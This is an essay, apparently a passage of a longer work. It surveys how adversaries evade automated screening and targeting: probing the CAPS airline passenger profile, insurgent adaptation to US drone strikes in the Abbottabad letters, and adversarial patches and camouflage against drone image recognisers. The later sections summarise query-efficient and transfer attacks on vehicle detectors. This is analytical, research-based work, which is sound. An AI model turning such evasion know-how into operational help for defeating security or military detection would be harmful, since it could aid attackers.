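Airport screening is closer to war than spam filtering is, because the opponent can be an organisation whose members use what others learn. In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration deployed CAPS, a system that scored airline passengers against a secret profile and selected the highest scorers for extra security measures. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, these came to include closer searches of the passengers themselves. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued that the secrecy of the profile did not matter much, because passengers could tell whether the system had selected them. A terrorist cell could send its members on ordinary flights, carrying nothing illegal, and see whom the guards searched. It could then assign the attack to a member whom the system consistently failed to select.

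Chakrabarti and Strauss compared this profile with purely random selection. They assumed that the airport could search 8 per cent of passengers closely. They also assumed, arbitrarily, that a close search would catch an armed attacker 75 per cent of the time and ordinary screening 25 per cent of the time. Under random selection, every attacker has an 8 per cent chance of a close search. Under the profile, the airport picks 6 per cent of passengers by score and 2 per cent at random, so an attacker who is certain to have a low score can be picked only as part of the random 2 per cent.

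| System | Calculation | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 | 29% |
| Profile, fully probed | 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98 | 26% |

Chakrabarti and Strauss call this a gap of four percentage points, but their own figures give three.

The gap is small compared with the profile's advantage against people who haven't probed it. On the same assumptions, a profile that flags half of all attackers would catch 51 per cent of them, 22 points more than random selection. Profiling would then catch more attackers overall unless nearly nine in ten had probed it fully. Chakrabarti and Strauss thought serious attackers would do so. They cited a Newsweek report that Mohammed Atta and other 11 September hijackers had flown on the same flights they later seized.

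A cell can make only a limited number of probes, so Chakrabarti and Strauss also simulated how many harmless flights it would need. They drew scores for terrorists and other passengers from bell curves, with the terrorists' scores higher on average, and simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of curves and number of probes. If the cell required its attacker to fly four times without being flagged, the profile did worse than random selection. If it required six, the score did not help identify terrorists at all. Making the profile more accurate hardly changed these results.

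A better profile does increase the number of members a cell has to try before it finds a suitable one. In the most accurate profile that Chakrabarti and Strauss described, terrorists averaged 70 points and everyone else 20, with a standard deviation of 20 in both groups. The top 6 per cent of ordinary passengers would then start at about 51 points, and only about one terrorist in six would score below that. A cell of 30 people would have about five suitable members on average, but a cell of three might well have none.

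Truly random selection avoids the problem because an opponent can't use past searches to predict the next one. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) found that many venues call it random selection when they search every nth person, which anyone in the queue can predict by counting.

### Probing can also put attackers off

Arnold Barnett, an operations researcher at MIT who had himself criticised passenger profiling, thought this argument too pessimistic. In *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, Martonosi and Barnett (2006) pointed out that an attacker whose probe brings bad news may give up.

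They imagined a lone terrorist who will attack only if he has at least a 25 per cent chance of success. Ordinary screening would stop him 20 per cent of the time and a close search 85 per cent of the time, and the profile has a 60 per cent chance of flagging him for the close search. If he doesn't probe, his chance of success is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.80, or 41 per cent, so he attacks. If he does probe, there is a 60 per cent chance he learns that the profile flags him. He would then have only a 15 per cent chance of success, so he abandons the plan. Otherwise he attacks with an 80 per cent chance of success. Probing therefore cuts the chance of a successful attack from 41 to 32 per cent.

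The example depends heavily on there being only one recruit. If a second recruit could also probe, and their chances of being flagged were independent, the chance that at least one of them went unflagged would be 64 per cent. The chance of a successful attack would then be 0.64 × 0.80, or about 51 per cent, which is worse than with no probing. Martonosi and Barnett say that similar examples exist for larger groups, but those would need different numbers. They also doubt that the independence assumption holds. If intelligence agencies can recognise links between members of a cell, flagging one member makes flagging the next more likely, and extra recruits help less.

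Later researchers modelled screening as a game in which attackers respond to the system, and most reached conclusions between the two positions. Cavusoglu, Koh and Raghunathan (2010), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Profiling for Transportation Security*, studied an arrangement like the original American one, in which staff search everyone the profile flags and machines screen the rest. They found that it beats having no profile only if the profile is good enough relative to the machines. With very good machines, it can make everything worse. A related paper, *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security*, concluded that the best possible profiling arrangement does at least as well as none, even when attackers game it. This is limited reassurance, because an operator who can tune everything perfectly can usually reduce the role of a bad profile until it does no harm.

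In *Profiling, Screening, and Criminal Recruitment*, Cotton and Li (2015) modeled a criminal group that chooses recruits by their visible traits, roughly as a cell does after probing. The best policy in their model only moderately restricts the officer who decides whom to screen. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016), working with the US Transportation Security Administration, assumed that the attacker can observe the screening strategy and looked for the best random mixture of checks.

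Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011), in *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, studied the reverse of a profile, a list of approved passengers who get lighter checks. In one of their examples, screening catches 60 per cent of attackers when it treats everyone alike. If half of all passengers join the list and their checks are cut by half, the rate falls to about 37 per cent in the approved line and rises to about 75 per cent in the other. With those figures, the list improves security as long as fewer than about two in five attackers get onto it. The same calculation applies to any rule that an opponent has partly learned, because the benefit depends on how many of the real targets know how to evade it.

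### When a failed probe kills

Chakrabarti and Strauss noticed a limit to their method. A cell can test a profile safely because an unarmed passenger has nothing to fear from a search. But to test whether the machines detect a weapon, someone has to carry one, and the police arrest him if the probe fails. They concluded that a cell cannot probe that kind of screening. Someone who probes a drone operator's criteria risks a harsher response than arrest.

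Debenedetti and colleagues put this into the theory of evasion. They objected that researchers had counted every probe equally, when a flagged probe may get an account closed and an unflagged one usually costs next to nothing. They proposed a total cost of

(all probes × basic cost) + (flagged probes × cost of a flag).

When existing attacks on an image classifier were measured in this way, at least half of the probes were flagged, and for one method 84 per cent were. This isn't surprising, because a search that repeatedly halves the range works fastest when each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. An opponent who needed ten answers to locate a threshold would therefore draw about five strikes.

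A prober who wants fewer strikes has to make more probes. In the standard puzzle, which gave the paper its title, the solver must find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, while breaking only a limited number of eggs. For a scale with 1,000 steps, the worst cases are as follows.

| Strikes the prober will accept | Most probes needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 45 |
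| 1 | 1,000 |

If he can accept only one loss, he has to start at the safe end and advance one step at a time. At one probe a day, this could take more than two and a half years, and the operator may have changed the rule by then. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives a method for cases between these extremes. If a flagged probe is 1,000 times as bad for the prober as an unflagged one, the method places the first probe only about a thousandth of the way along the range. As that ratio approaches infinity, the method becomes the step-by-step search.

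An attacker fares worse against image recognisers. The most efficient attack that Debenedetti and colleagues measured typically took 328 probes, 244 of which were flagged. Their more careful version cut the flags by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, which would still leave about 100. Using empty vehicles as probes would spare their crews, but no army is likely to sacrifice a hundred vehicles to learn how to disguise one.

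An evader who doesn't know the exact threshold can still look for behaviour that seems safe and stick to it. But he has to rely on the absence of strikes, which is weak evidence. A drone crew may hold fire because of bad weather or nearby civilians, or to see whom a man meets. There may also be no drone overhead.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fighter thinks it equally likely that the operator's rule does or does not flag a certain kind of truck, and that if it does, each trip has a 5 per cent chance of ending in a strike. After one safe trip, he should still put the chance that the rule flags the truck at 49 per cent. After ten, it is 37 per cent. He needs 43 safe trips to get it below 10 per cent, and if the rule does flag the truck, he has an 89 per cent chance of being hit before he completes them. This calculation assumes that each trip is an independent test. If a crew is holding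 fire for weeks in order to follow him, his safe trips in that time all have the same explanation, and he learns almost nothing from them. A passenger testing CAPS learned far more from each flight, because he could see whether the guards searched him.

Strikes are easier to notice than their absence but may be just as hard to interpret. Suppose a missile kills a man who was carrying a phone, riding in a pickup and leaving a commander's house. Any of these may have prompted the strike, or an informant may have named him. Because he is dead, he can't repeat the trip without the phone to test whether it mattered, as Lowd and Meek's prober would.

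When a strike kills a fighter, his organisation may learn something from it, since his comrades know roughly where he had been and what he was carrying. But they don't know what the drone crew saw or which sign the crew acted on. They also hear advice mainly from survivors. If strikes kill one fighter in ten each year whatever precautions fighters take, nine in ten of those who adopt a useless precaution will survive the year and may recommend it to others.

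The group has a few cases in which the operator attacked and a vast number in which nothing happened, for reasons it doesn't know. The engineers who built Lavender had much the same kind of data about militants. Vorobeychik and Li's result requires better data, a fair sample of cases with the operator's actual decision on each.

### Safer sources of knowledge

An evader can avoid most of these risks by learning from something other than his own probes, most simply from what other people have published. The US government kept the details of CAPS secret, but Chakrabarti and Strauss pieced together a fairly full account from news reports, interviews with airport staff, leaks in the Congressional Record and prototypes by companies bidding to build later versions. Officials' remarks about signature strikes and the leaked SKYNET slides are similar sources. An opponent can seldom learn weights or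 thresholds from them, but he can learn which features to consider, which Lowd and Meek, and Nelson and colleagues, assumed he already knew.

Opponents can also learn from past strikes, as al-Qaeda and other groups have tried to do. A long campaign gives a group many more examples than it could bear to produce on purpose, and it suffers those losses whether or not it learns from them. Each example is still ambiguous, but a pattern across a hundred strikes is harder to attribute to chance than a single death.

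An opponent that captures equipment can remove the danger of probing altogether. Debenedetti and colleagues note that decision-based attacks also work for someone who has the device, even if its hardware hides the model inside. If an army recovers a working image recogniser from a crashed drone, it can test as many pictures as it likes, without risk when one is flagged. The low probe counts from the spam and image research then become realistic again, at least until the operator updates the software. A scoring system such as Lavender is less exposed to capture, because the operator can run it on computers far from the front.

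An opponent who hasn't captured a drone can do most of his experiments on a public model that resembles the operator's, because recognisers trained on similar pictures for similar tasks often make some of the same mistakes. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) describes a method that uses substitute models to guide its probes of the real one, which makes the search more efficient. How much this helps depends on how similar the models are, which the opponent can't measure from the public model alone. A disguise that works on the public model may fail the first time he uses it against a drone.

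## How insurgents have adapted to drones and to rules of engagement

An armed group under drone attack knows which of its members have died, but it usually has to guess what led to the strike. Al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan tried to work this out for almost seven years. In May 2011, US forces raided Osama bin Laden's house in Abbottabad, killed him, and seized many of the leaders' letters from that period. The CIA released most of the collection in 2017.

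### The Abbottabad letters

Bryce Loidolt, a researcher at the US National Defense University, used this collection in *Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (2022) to test rival claims about the American campaign. He gathered names, nicknames and phrases that al-Qaeda's leaders used from letters the government had already released. He then searched more than 25,000 documents for those terms, added new ones as he found them and searched again. He also looked through all the documents of 100 pages or fewer. This left him with over 400 documents in Arabic. Just over 250 were letters to, from or between senior leaders, about 100 were family letters, and the rest were mostly budgets, manuals, reports and draft statements.

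Loidolt decided beforehand what would count as damage from the strikes. Leaders' failure to name a successor for someone who had died, or doubts about the successor they had, would indicate that the group was running short of skilled people. Meeting less and taking longer to decide things would indicate that it was becoming less efficient. Sending new arrivals elsewhere would suggest that leaders no longer trusted their refuge in the tribal areas, the districts along the Afghan border that include North and South Waziristan. The best evidence was a leader's statement explicitly blaming the strikes. Where a letter mentioned a problem without giving its cause, Loidolt looked for other explanations.

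The letters cover only the top of the organisation, and only until May 2011. Their writers may also have misled one another, so Loidolt compared several letters where he could. He assumed that problems the letters did not mention did not exist, which is risky because people do not always write down what worries them. He was less concerned that bin Laden might have removed some of the letters, because the files include messages marked "very secret" and others that the sender had asked him to destroy.

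### Six years of loose habits

The United States began its drone strikes in Pakistan in June 2004 and greatly increased them in 2008. The letters contain little sign of alarm in those years. In March 2006 Sheikh Saeed, who managed al-Qaeda's money, told bin Laden that the more precautions the group took, the less work it got done. In the spring of 2008 the group's leaders were still receiving visitors, including a Taliban delegation and an Al Jazeera journalist. One senior member recalled moving about "with total freedom". In 2009 Saeed arranged an intensive course for future leaders.

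The formal restrictions came in 2010. In April, bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, ordered a halt to meetings. That summer Attiya Abd al-Rahman, who had just replaced Saeed after a strike killed him, proposed stopping much of the group's activity in the tribal areas, and bin Laden agreed. By the autumn some members could not travel by car at all. In October, bin Laden told al-Zawahiri to deal with everyone else through one or two messengers, even if that delayed the work. In January 2011 he ordered the whole organisation out of Waziristan.

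Lower-ranking fighters described a different timetable. In *My Drone War*, Pir Zubair Shah (2012), a reporter from Waziristan, recounts a night he spent in Peshawar asking people about a strike in early 2009. Two Taliban fighters told him that the Taliban and al-Qaeda had stopped using electronic devices, no longer gathered in large numbers even to pray, and slept outdoors. But the letters from 2009 describe a series of meetings.

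The fighters may have taken the danger seriously before their leaders did, or they may have been describing precautions that many people ignored. Al-Qaeda had written security rules by the summer of 2008, but Loidolt (2024) argues in *Lethal Targeting and Adaptation Failure in Terrorist Groups* that lower-level members resist such measures, so leaders have to enforce them, which is hard in a loosely run group. One of Shah's fighters gave a good reason for resisting: "We can't sleep in the jungle the whole of our lives." In models of gaming, a disguise usually burdens the evader only once, but these men faced the burden every night.

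### What the leaders thought was giving them away

The letters contain little evidence that al-Qaeda worked out the American criteria. Early in 2011, after a strike had narrowly missed him, Attiya wrote that motorcycles were getting bombed and that "any message and any movement is danger". If he had identified the sign that drew attacks, he could have avoided that alone instead of regarding everything as dangerous.

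Bin Laden thought mainly in terms of place. He decided on the full evacuation after continued reports about the strikes and after reading annotated excerpts from *Obama's Wars*, a book by the American journalist Bob Woodward that described US surveillance of the tribal areas. He wrote to Attiya that the region had been "very heavily revealed" and that once the group dispersed, the Americans could no longer concentrate their cameras on it. Learning from published sources in this way spares an opponent the danger of probing. But Bin Laden used the book to learn how closely the Americans were watching, not to develop a theory about which behaviour made them fire, and he could have reached the same decision from a map of past strikes.

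Some of the precautions matched what outsiders know of the criteria for signature strikes. A drone crew might look for signs such as large gatherings and vehicles full of armed men. But guerrillas avoid both whenever the enemy has aircraft, so the match is weak evidence that al-Qaeda had inferred anything about this particular enemy.

Bin Laden also believed that American technology could not catch a fighter who made no security error, as he assured Attiya less than a week before his death. By that reasoning, anyone the Americans caught must have made an error, so no strike could have corrected the belief. A leader who reasons this way will keep tightening precautions without learning which of them work.

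Al-Qaeda also looked for technical defenses against drones, with little success. Burgers and Romaniuk (2017), in *Learning and Adapting*, describe failed research projects and online forums that offered supporters rewards for ideas, most of which were useless. They credit only one contributor with reasonably coherent advice, a suspected former al-Qaeda intelligence chief who was killed by a drone strike in early 2013.

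### Hunting informers

Al-Qaeda could look for people who were helping the drone operators even if it did not know how they chose targets. In a 2009 book on how to judge captured spies, the al-Qaeda commander Abu Yahya al-Libi called spy networks the enemy's eyes. Bin Laden called the tribal areas a "circle of espionage" in a letter quoted in the Washington Institute's *Dodging the Drones* (2012).

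At a tribal meeting in late 2009, al-Qaeda, the Pakistani Taliban and other groups created a unit, the Lashkar-e-Khorasan, to find and kill informers. The unit filmed their confessions and left their bodies in public with notes that named the offence.

The suspicion had a basis, though the two Taliban fighters in Peshawar did not know it. Officers of Pakistan's military intelligence service were in another room of the same guesthouse, telling Shah how they helped the Americans pick targets from drone images. The Daily Beast's *Obama's Deadly Informants* follows a man called Noor, whom a Pakistani soldier recruited to help find foreign fighters in North Waziristan. In late 2009 Noor's task was to find the leader of a group of Central Asian militants.

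It is harder to establish whether killing alleged collaborators made the drones less effective. Bauer, Reese and Ruby (2022), in *Does Insurgent Selective Punishment Deter Collaboration?*, compared the dates of these killings with the results of drone strikes. They found that strikes killed half as many militant leaders and fighters after the killings, which they concluded probably worked by deterring future spying.

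Timing could account for part of this. According to Burgers and Romaniuk, the spy-hunting units tried to kill suspects within 24 hours of a strike. If the units reacted most violently to the deadliest strikes, the next strike would probably have killed fewer people anyway, so the comparison has to allow for how deadly the earlier strikes were. Fighters were also gathering in smaller groups by 2010, which would reduce deaths per strike even if the Americans had as many informers as before.

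The theory behind the finding also assumes that the militants mostly killed real informers. Scholars of civil war expect selective violence to work because it assures everyone else that they will be safe if they comply. But the press report excerpted in IRE's *Drone War Spurs Militants to Deadly Reprisals* called the hunts "often more witch hunt than investigation". A villager who thinks the militants might kill him whatever he does has less reason to stay silent. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* found that coalition forces in Iraq received more tips after insurgents killed civilians and fewer after government forces did so by accident. The two findings are compatible if people in Waziristan saw the victims as spies or were too frightened to talk.

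Killing an informer can protect a fighter who keeps the same house, car and friends. He looks just as suspicious as before, but the operator has one fewer source to report it. This differs from the standard model of gaming, in which the evader changes his own behaviour. Most of the harm falls on the people whom the militants accuse of informing.

The fear of spies also damaged the groups themselves. The political scientist Asfandyar Mir studied the campaign from 2004 to 2014, using interviews with surviving members of al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban among other evidence. In *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, he reports that leaders and ordinary members regularly suspected one another of working for the drone program. Both groups had trouble absorbing the recruits they could find, because any newcomer might be a spy.

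### When fighters exchange their phones

The best evidence that fighters understood a particular proxy involves phones. American forces often located a target by his handset or its SIM card, which identifies a phone to the network. This works only if the target is the one carrying it.

In February 2014 Jeremy Scahill and Glenn Greenwald reported in The Intercept that some Taliban leaders knew about this method and had their men exchange SIM cards at random. Their source, a former drone operator who had worked with the US military's Joint Special Operations Command, also said that other targets, unaware that their phones were being tracked, lent them to friends and relatives.

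Exchanging phones at random and lending a phone to a brother look the same from the air, since either way one man's phone ends up with another. Random exchange suggests that the insurgents knew how they were being targeted, because it leaves nobody sure which number will reach whom and has no other obvious purpose. Lending a phone to a brother needs no such explanation. Giving up phones altogether, as Shah's fighters said they had done, is somewhere in between, because people have long known that governments listen to calls, and a fugitive might stop calling without ever having heard of a drone. But the account of random exchange comes from one unnamed man on the American side, who was describing what his opponents intended.

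To evade tracking by exchanging SIM cards, the fighters only had to understand that the operator was following a card rather than a person, and they could do it without learning a threshold or a set of weights. Exchanging cards also let them keep using phones, though it caused some confusion and shifted the danger to whoever held the card next.

Frequently swapping SIM cards or handsets could also help the operator find a target, because the SKYNET analysts treated it as a possible sign of a courier. Swapping can therefore defeat the tracking of one phone but raise a man's score in a system that compares millions of phones, much as the harmless words added by the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' paper became signs of spam.

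### Cemeteries and villages

Rules of engagement are a force's orders about when it may open fire. They define what troops may attack and usually list exclusions, such as kinds of places troops must not hit. An insurgent who can gain the protection of an exclusion doesn't have to hide the signs that mark him as a fighter. Exclusions are also easier to learn than the criteria for an attack, because many follow from law or custom and governments like to publicize their restraint.

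The best-known case comes from Afghanistan, where the camera on an American Predator drone recorded a large group of men standing in rows in the open, near a vehicle, in July 2006. NBC News' *U.S. passes up chance to strike Taliban*, published that September, put their number at about 190 and described them as suspected Taliban. Army intelligence officers told the network they had been ready to fire, but the rules of engagement prohibited attacks on cemeteries. One said "we were so excited" to have the group in view, but frustration followed.

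The military's account made the decision sound less automatic. In a statement quoted by CBS News, it said that US forces had considered an attack, watched the group for a considerable time, and judged that the men were in a cemetery and were probably holding a funeral for Taliban insurgents. A follow-up, NBC News' *Army to probe unauthorized release of photo*, carried the heading "Funerals not necessarily safe from battle". If commanders had some discretion, being in a cemetery did not guarantee protection.

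Neither account shows that the men were exploiting the rule. People hold funerals in cemeteries whether or not a drone is overhead, and the Taliban had dead to bury. Mourners also stand in rows at Muslim funeral prayers. The evidence would be much stronger if fighters had met in cemeteries with nobody to bury, or had begun to do so after September 2006, when news reports made the rule public. Defence officials seem to have disliked the publicity, since they first tried to stop further publication of the photograph.

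A few days after civilians died in an incident in Kandahar province on 24 October 2006, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, General James Jones, suggested that the Taliban's use of human shields might have caused the deaths. *Taliban Tactics May Have Led to Civilian Deaths* (Gilmore, 2006) quotes him as saying that insurgents "do not play by the same rules". NATO and the Afghan defence ministry were still investigating at the time.

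Investigations did not always support claims that insurgents had used human shields. Common Dreams (2009) argued that the US military's own report on a May 2009 airstrike contradicted its "human shields" argument, and that the press had failed to notice. The report estimated that 26 civilians had died. According to the Associated Press, the crew had not strictly followed the rules for bombing.

Fighters may be among civilians because they live there, because walls stop bullets, or because they know the enemy will hesitate to bomb a house. Only in the last case are they exploiting the rules, and it is seldom clear from a single incident which reason applied. A change in the rules gives a better test. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new coalition commander in Afghanistan, restricted airstrikes on houses, and NATO published parts of his order. If fighters were adapting to the rules,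 they should have used houses more often after that, especially where they had previously had little reason to. Soldiers complained that the Taliban were doing so. To tell whether this was a response to the order or how the Taliban already fought, someone would have to compare where fighters took cover before and after it.

### The price of hiding

Strikes damaged al-Qaeda by killing people, and al-Qaeda also damaged itself by hiding from them. Several scholars had expected it to cope well with both. Jenna Jordan argued that bureaucratic organisations replace their leaders fairly easily. Paul Cruickshank thought that al-Qaeda's decentralised structure had let it keep plotting attacks on the West during the campaign.

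Jordan's view of replacements fits the early years better than the later ones. In early 2008 the group filled most vacancies easily, except in the branch that planned attacks abroad. That branch's new chief, Abu Saleh al-Somali, described himself as "not competent", and when bin Laden asked for someone better in August 2009, Attiya replied that strikes had killed the men he would have chosen. By mid-2010 the shortage had spread, and in one letter Attiya reported ten deaths and named no replacements. The decline was uneven, though. The new chief of operations in Pakistan was, by one account, better than his dead cousin, and in November 2010 Attiya could still list more than a dozen possible future leaders.

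Delays were a more direct result of hiding. In March 2010 al-Qaeda's North African branch asked whether to accept a truce with Mauritania, and in October bin Laden was still referring the question to a committee. The restrictions held up the transfer of $1 million to the group and the release of one of bin Laden's recorded statements. After his narrow escape, Attiya warned bin Laden to expect the next letter in two months, perhaps three. Relying on one or two messengers also made each of them more valuable to the Americans.

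Cruickshank's argument is better supported. Loidolt found mixed evidence that the leaders lost control of their subordinates. Some members disobeyed or wanted to leave, but the group had faced similar trouble before the restrictions, and by 2010 it was also short of money. In May of that year it still sent 15 militants to attack Bagram, the large American air base in Afghanistan. It also kept working on a plan to attack oil tankers. *Managed Risks, Managed Expectations* (Loidolt, 2021) attributes the end of that plan to the arrest of its organiser in the Pakistani city of Quetta, not to a drone.

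To escape the drones, militants moved from the tribal areas to cities such as Karachi, where a strike would endanger many civilians, but the arrest shows that they could still be arrested there. Al-Qaeda had gone to the tribal areas in the first place because the authorities kept arresting its members in cities. When bin Laden ordered the evacuation, some of the men refused to go and told Attiya that they "preferred death to being arrested".

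Mir agrees with Loidolt about the damage but gives more weight to fear. His paper *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* (International Security, 2018) attributes results like those in Waziristan to how well a government knows the local population and how fast it can act on a lead. After 2008 the Americans were good at both, and the targeted groups lost bases and members. The constant expectation of a strike also made it hard for them to move or communicate.

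Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, found that the drone program was associated with 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks a month in the affected area, which had seen about 21 a month in the year before. The strikes did too little damage to explain the whole fall, and Mir and Moore attributed much of the rest to insurgents who held back because they expected to be hit. This evidence suggests that an operator can gain even when its opponents evade strikes and survive, because fighters who avoid all visible activity also avoid most of the visible ways of fighting.

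Hiding kept some people alive. Al-Zawahiri, whom bin Laden had told to see almost nobody, survived until an American drone killed him in Kabul in 2022. Attiya had to keep the organisation running and took more risks, and a strike killed him in August 2011. Two cases are weak evidence, but the letters repeatedly describe the same trade-off between staying hidden and running the organisation. The people who handled the money, recruits and messages could not disappear as completely as their leaders.

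How much a group loses by hiding depends on what it is trying to do. According to the Washington Institute's article, hiding had little effect on the Afghan Taliban, who went on collecting taxes and settling disputes in their own districts. Al-Qaeda, however, needed time and contact to prepare attacks in distant countries. Its bomb-making courses had once lasted a month or more, but some were cut to a few days. Faisal Shahzad trained for five days with the Pakistani Taliban, and the car bomb he left in Times Square in May 2010 failed to explode.

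## How image recognition on drones is deceived

The militants in Waziristan were hiding from people who watched video. Some drones now also use image-recognition software, whose mistakes differ from a person's. In late May 2026, Russian military trucks began appearing in Ukraine with bold white patterns over their dark green paint. The patterns make a truck much easier for a person to notice, but the Russians apparently hope that software will no longer recognise it as a truck.

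### Why software and people make different mistakes

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at the Military Academy of Belgium, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that image recognition software learns which colours, patterns, textures and gradients in its training pictures go with each label. In Ukraine, forest green paint and the letter "Z" that marks Russian vehicles would be obvious cues.

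Neither cue defines a truck, and a crew can cover up both in an afternoon. A person seeing a striped truck for the first time still recognizes the wheels, cab and cargo bed, and has seen enough painted vehicles to disregard the paint. If a program is trained only on green trucks, nothing in its training data distinguishes the paint from the truck. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a note from the University of Texas Radionavigation Lab, calls this reliance on very specific features "brittleness".

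People have weaknesses too. A tired pilot may miss a green truck parked under trees, even though its warm engine stands out in an infrared picture. Ordinary camouflage exploits that kind of weakness and can work against both people and software.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained classifier get it wrong. Let x be a picture, as a list of pixel brightnesses, and let s(x) be the classifier's score for "truck". The classifier reports a truck if s(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold. The pictures that score exactly t form the decision boundary.

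Now take a picture x of a truck that the recogniser gets right. An adversarial example is a picture x + δ that still shows a truck but for which s(x + δ) < t. The change δ has to stay within one of two limits:

- If the change is small, no pixel's brightness moves by more than a tiny amount ε.
- If the change is confined, pixels may change as much as the maker likes, but only within a chosen region, such as the truck's roof.

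A change too faint to see can deceive image recognition because small effects add up over many pixels, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Suppose, with invented figures, that a picture has 250,000 pixels and that changing any one of them by one step of brightness moves the score for "truck" by a millionth. If every pixel changes by two steps in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 2 × 250,000 × 0.000001 = 0.5, which could take a truck from 0.9 to 0.4. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.001, because most of the individual effects cancel out, so the deception depends on knowing which way to change each pixel.

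Changes this faint are of little use outdoors. Even on a screen, they work poorly against a detector, a recogniser that must find objects in a larger scene as well as name them. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested two published methods of adding noise to aerial pictures of cars. It measured average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when the detector finds more of the vehicles and gives fewer false alarms. One method lowered the score from 98.3 to 83.5, and the other only to 98.0. Physical tests therefore mostly use bold changes to part or all of the vehicle.

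An out-of-distribution input is unlike the recogniser's training images. Its maker need not have designed it to cross the decision boundary and may not know how the recogniser will classify it. A decoy, by contrast, is made to look like a real target. Russia, for example, has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases, apparently to draw missiles onto empty concrete.

| Deception | What its maker does | Would it fool a person? | What its maker needs to know |
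|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Chooses a change that crosses the decision boundary | Usually not | The recogniser, its answers, or a similar recogniser |
| Out-of-distribution input | Gives the object a look missing from the training pictures | Usually not | Roughly what those pictures show |
| Decoy | Makes something that resembles a target | Often, at least briefly | What the target looks like |

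The categories overlap, since a pattern can be both computed and unfamiliar. But a computed pattern comes with some evidence that it works, at least on the model its maker used, while one that is only unfamiliar has to be tested before anyone knows whether it works.

### Full access, queries and transfer

The maker of an adversarial example can learn which way to change the pixels in three ways. The best is through full access to the detector, which *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) defines as knowing its architecture, its parameters and the formula used to train it. The paper treats results obtained this way as an upper limit on how vulnerable the detector is. With query access, the maker can only submit images and see the detector's outputs, and typically needs hundreds of queries for one image. With neither, the maker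 can design the change against a similar model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one.

The best-known example is a 3D-printed toy turtle that a Google image classifier labelled a rifle from almost every angle. Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok, then at MIT, described it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Earlier physical examples had tended to stop working when the camera moved, but the turtle kept fooling the classifier as the viewpoint changed. However, it was small and photographed at close range, and its makers had full access to the classifier, while an army seldom has that much information about its enemy's drone.

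How well an attack transfers from one detector to another varies widely. Fang and colleagues, some of whom work at the US Army Research Laboratory, digitally recoloured whole cars in aerial pictures from New Zealand. Colouring designed against one detector, Faster R-CNN, lowered the average precision of three others from more than 95 to between 19 and 34. Colouring designed against a second detector, ViTDet, lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision to 11.4, whereas colouring designed against Faster R-CNN itself lowered it only to 22.9. The colouring may transfer partly because it makes cars look like the houses, trees or grass around them, which would make them harder for any detector to find.

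Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) reported much less impressive results in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They designed flat roof decals, two metres across, with full access to two models, then tried them on nine others in a simulated city. To isolate the effect of the pattern, they subtracted the failures caused by an ordinary decal of the same size. Some of the models were segmenters, which label every pixel in a picture, and four were detectors, which draw boxes round objects. The decal that used only printable colours added 60 percentage points to the failure rate of one segmenter it had not been designed for, although that model behaved oddly on unaltered pictures too. It added 13 points for the segmenter it had been designed for and less than 2 points for a larger version of the same model. No decal added more than 3 points for any detector.

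The two studies' results differ partly because Fang and colleagues could fit the colouring to each picture separately, while Shrestha and colleagues needed one decal for every vehicle, height and angle. When Shrestha and colleagues tested both approaches on 24 overhead pictures, printable decals fitted to individual pictures defeated the segmenter every time, while the general-purpose decal defeated it in 42 per cent. An army painting a truck needs a general-purpose design, because it can't repaint the truck for each frame of the enemy's video.

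### What happens outdoors

Woo and Lee compared results on a screen with results from printed patterns and real cars. Their detector was YOLOv3, an old design from 2018, which they had trained further on overhead pictures of cars. On the screen, patterns on the ground around a car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence that an object was there by 86 per cent on average, against 73 per cent for a pattern on the roof. Outdoors, seen from about 40 metres up, the roof pattern worked better, cutting confidence by between 66 and 80 per cent, while patterns around the car cut it by 57 per cent in one test and 25 per cent in another. Woo and Lee suggest this is because a roof pattern moves with the car and stays in view, whereas small errors of placement or viewpoint spoil a pattern on the ground.

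The roof pattern was less reliable when viewed from a drone at 60 metres. The detector kept 21 per cent of its confidence in one test and 75 per cent in another, which used different cars and lighting. The table of outdoor results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so some or all of these measurements may be older than the paper. They are also averages of confidence, and a detector whose confidence has halved may still report a car if its threshold is low enough.

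Shrestha and colleagues varied height and angle much more systematically, though only in simulation. These are the results for the segmenter they designed the decal to fool, with the decal seen from almost directly overhead.

| Camera height | Views in which the decal defeated the segmenter |
|---|---|
| 19 to 30 metres | 69% |
| 30 to 40 metres | 18% |
| 40 to 50 metres | 7% |
| 50 to 63 metres | 4% |

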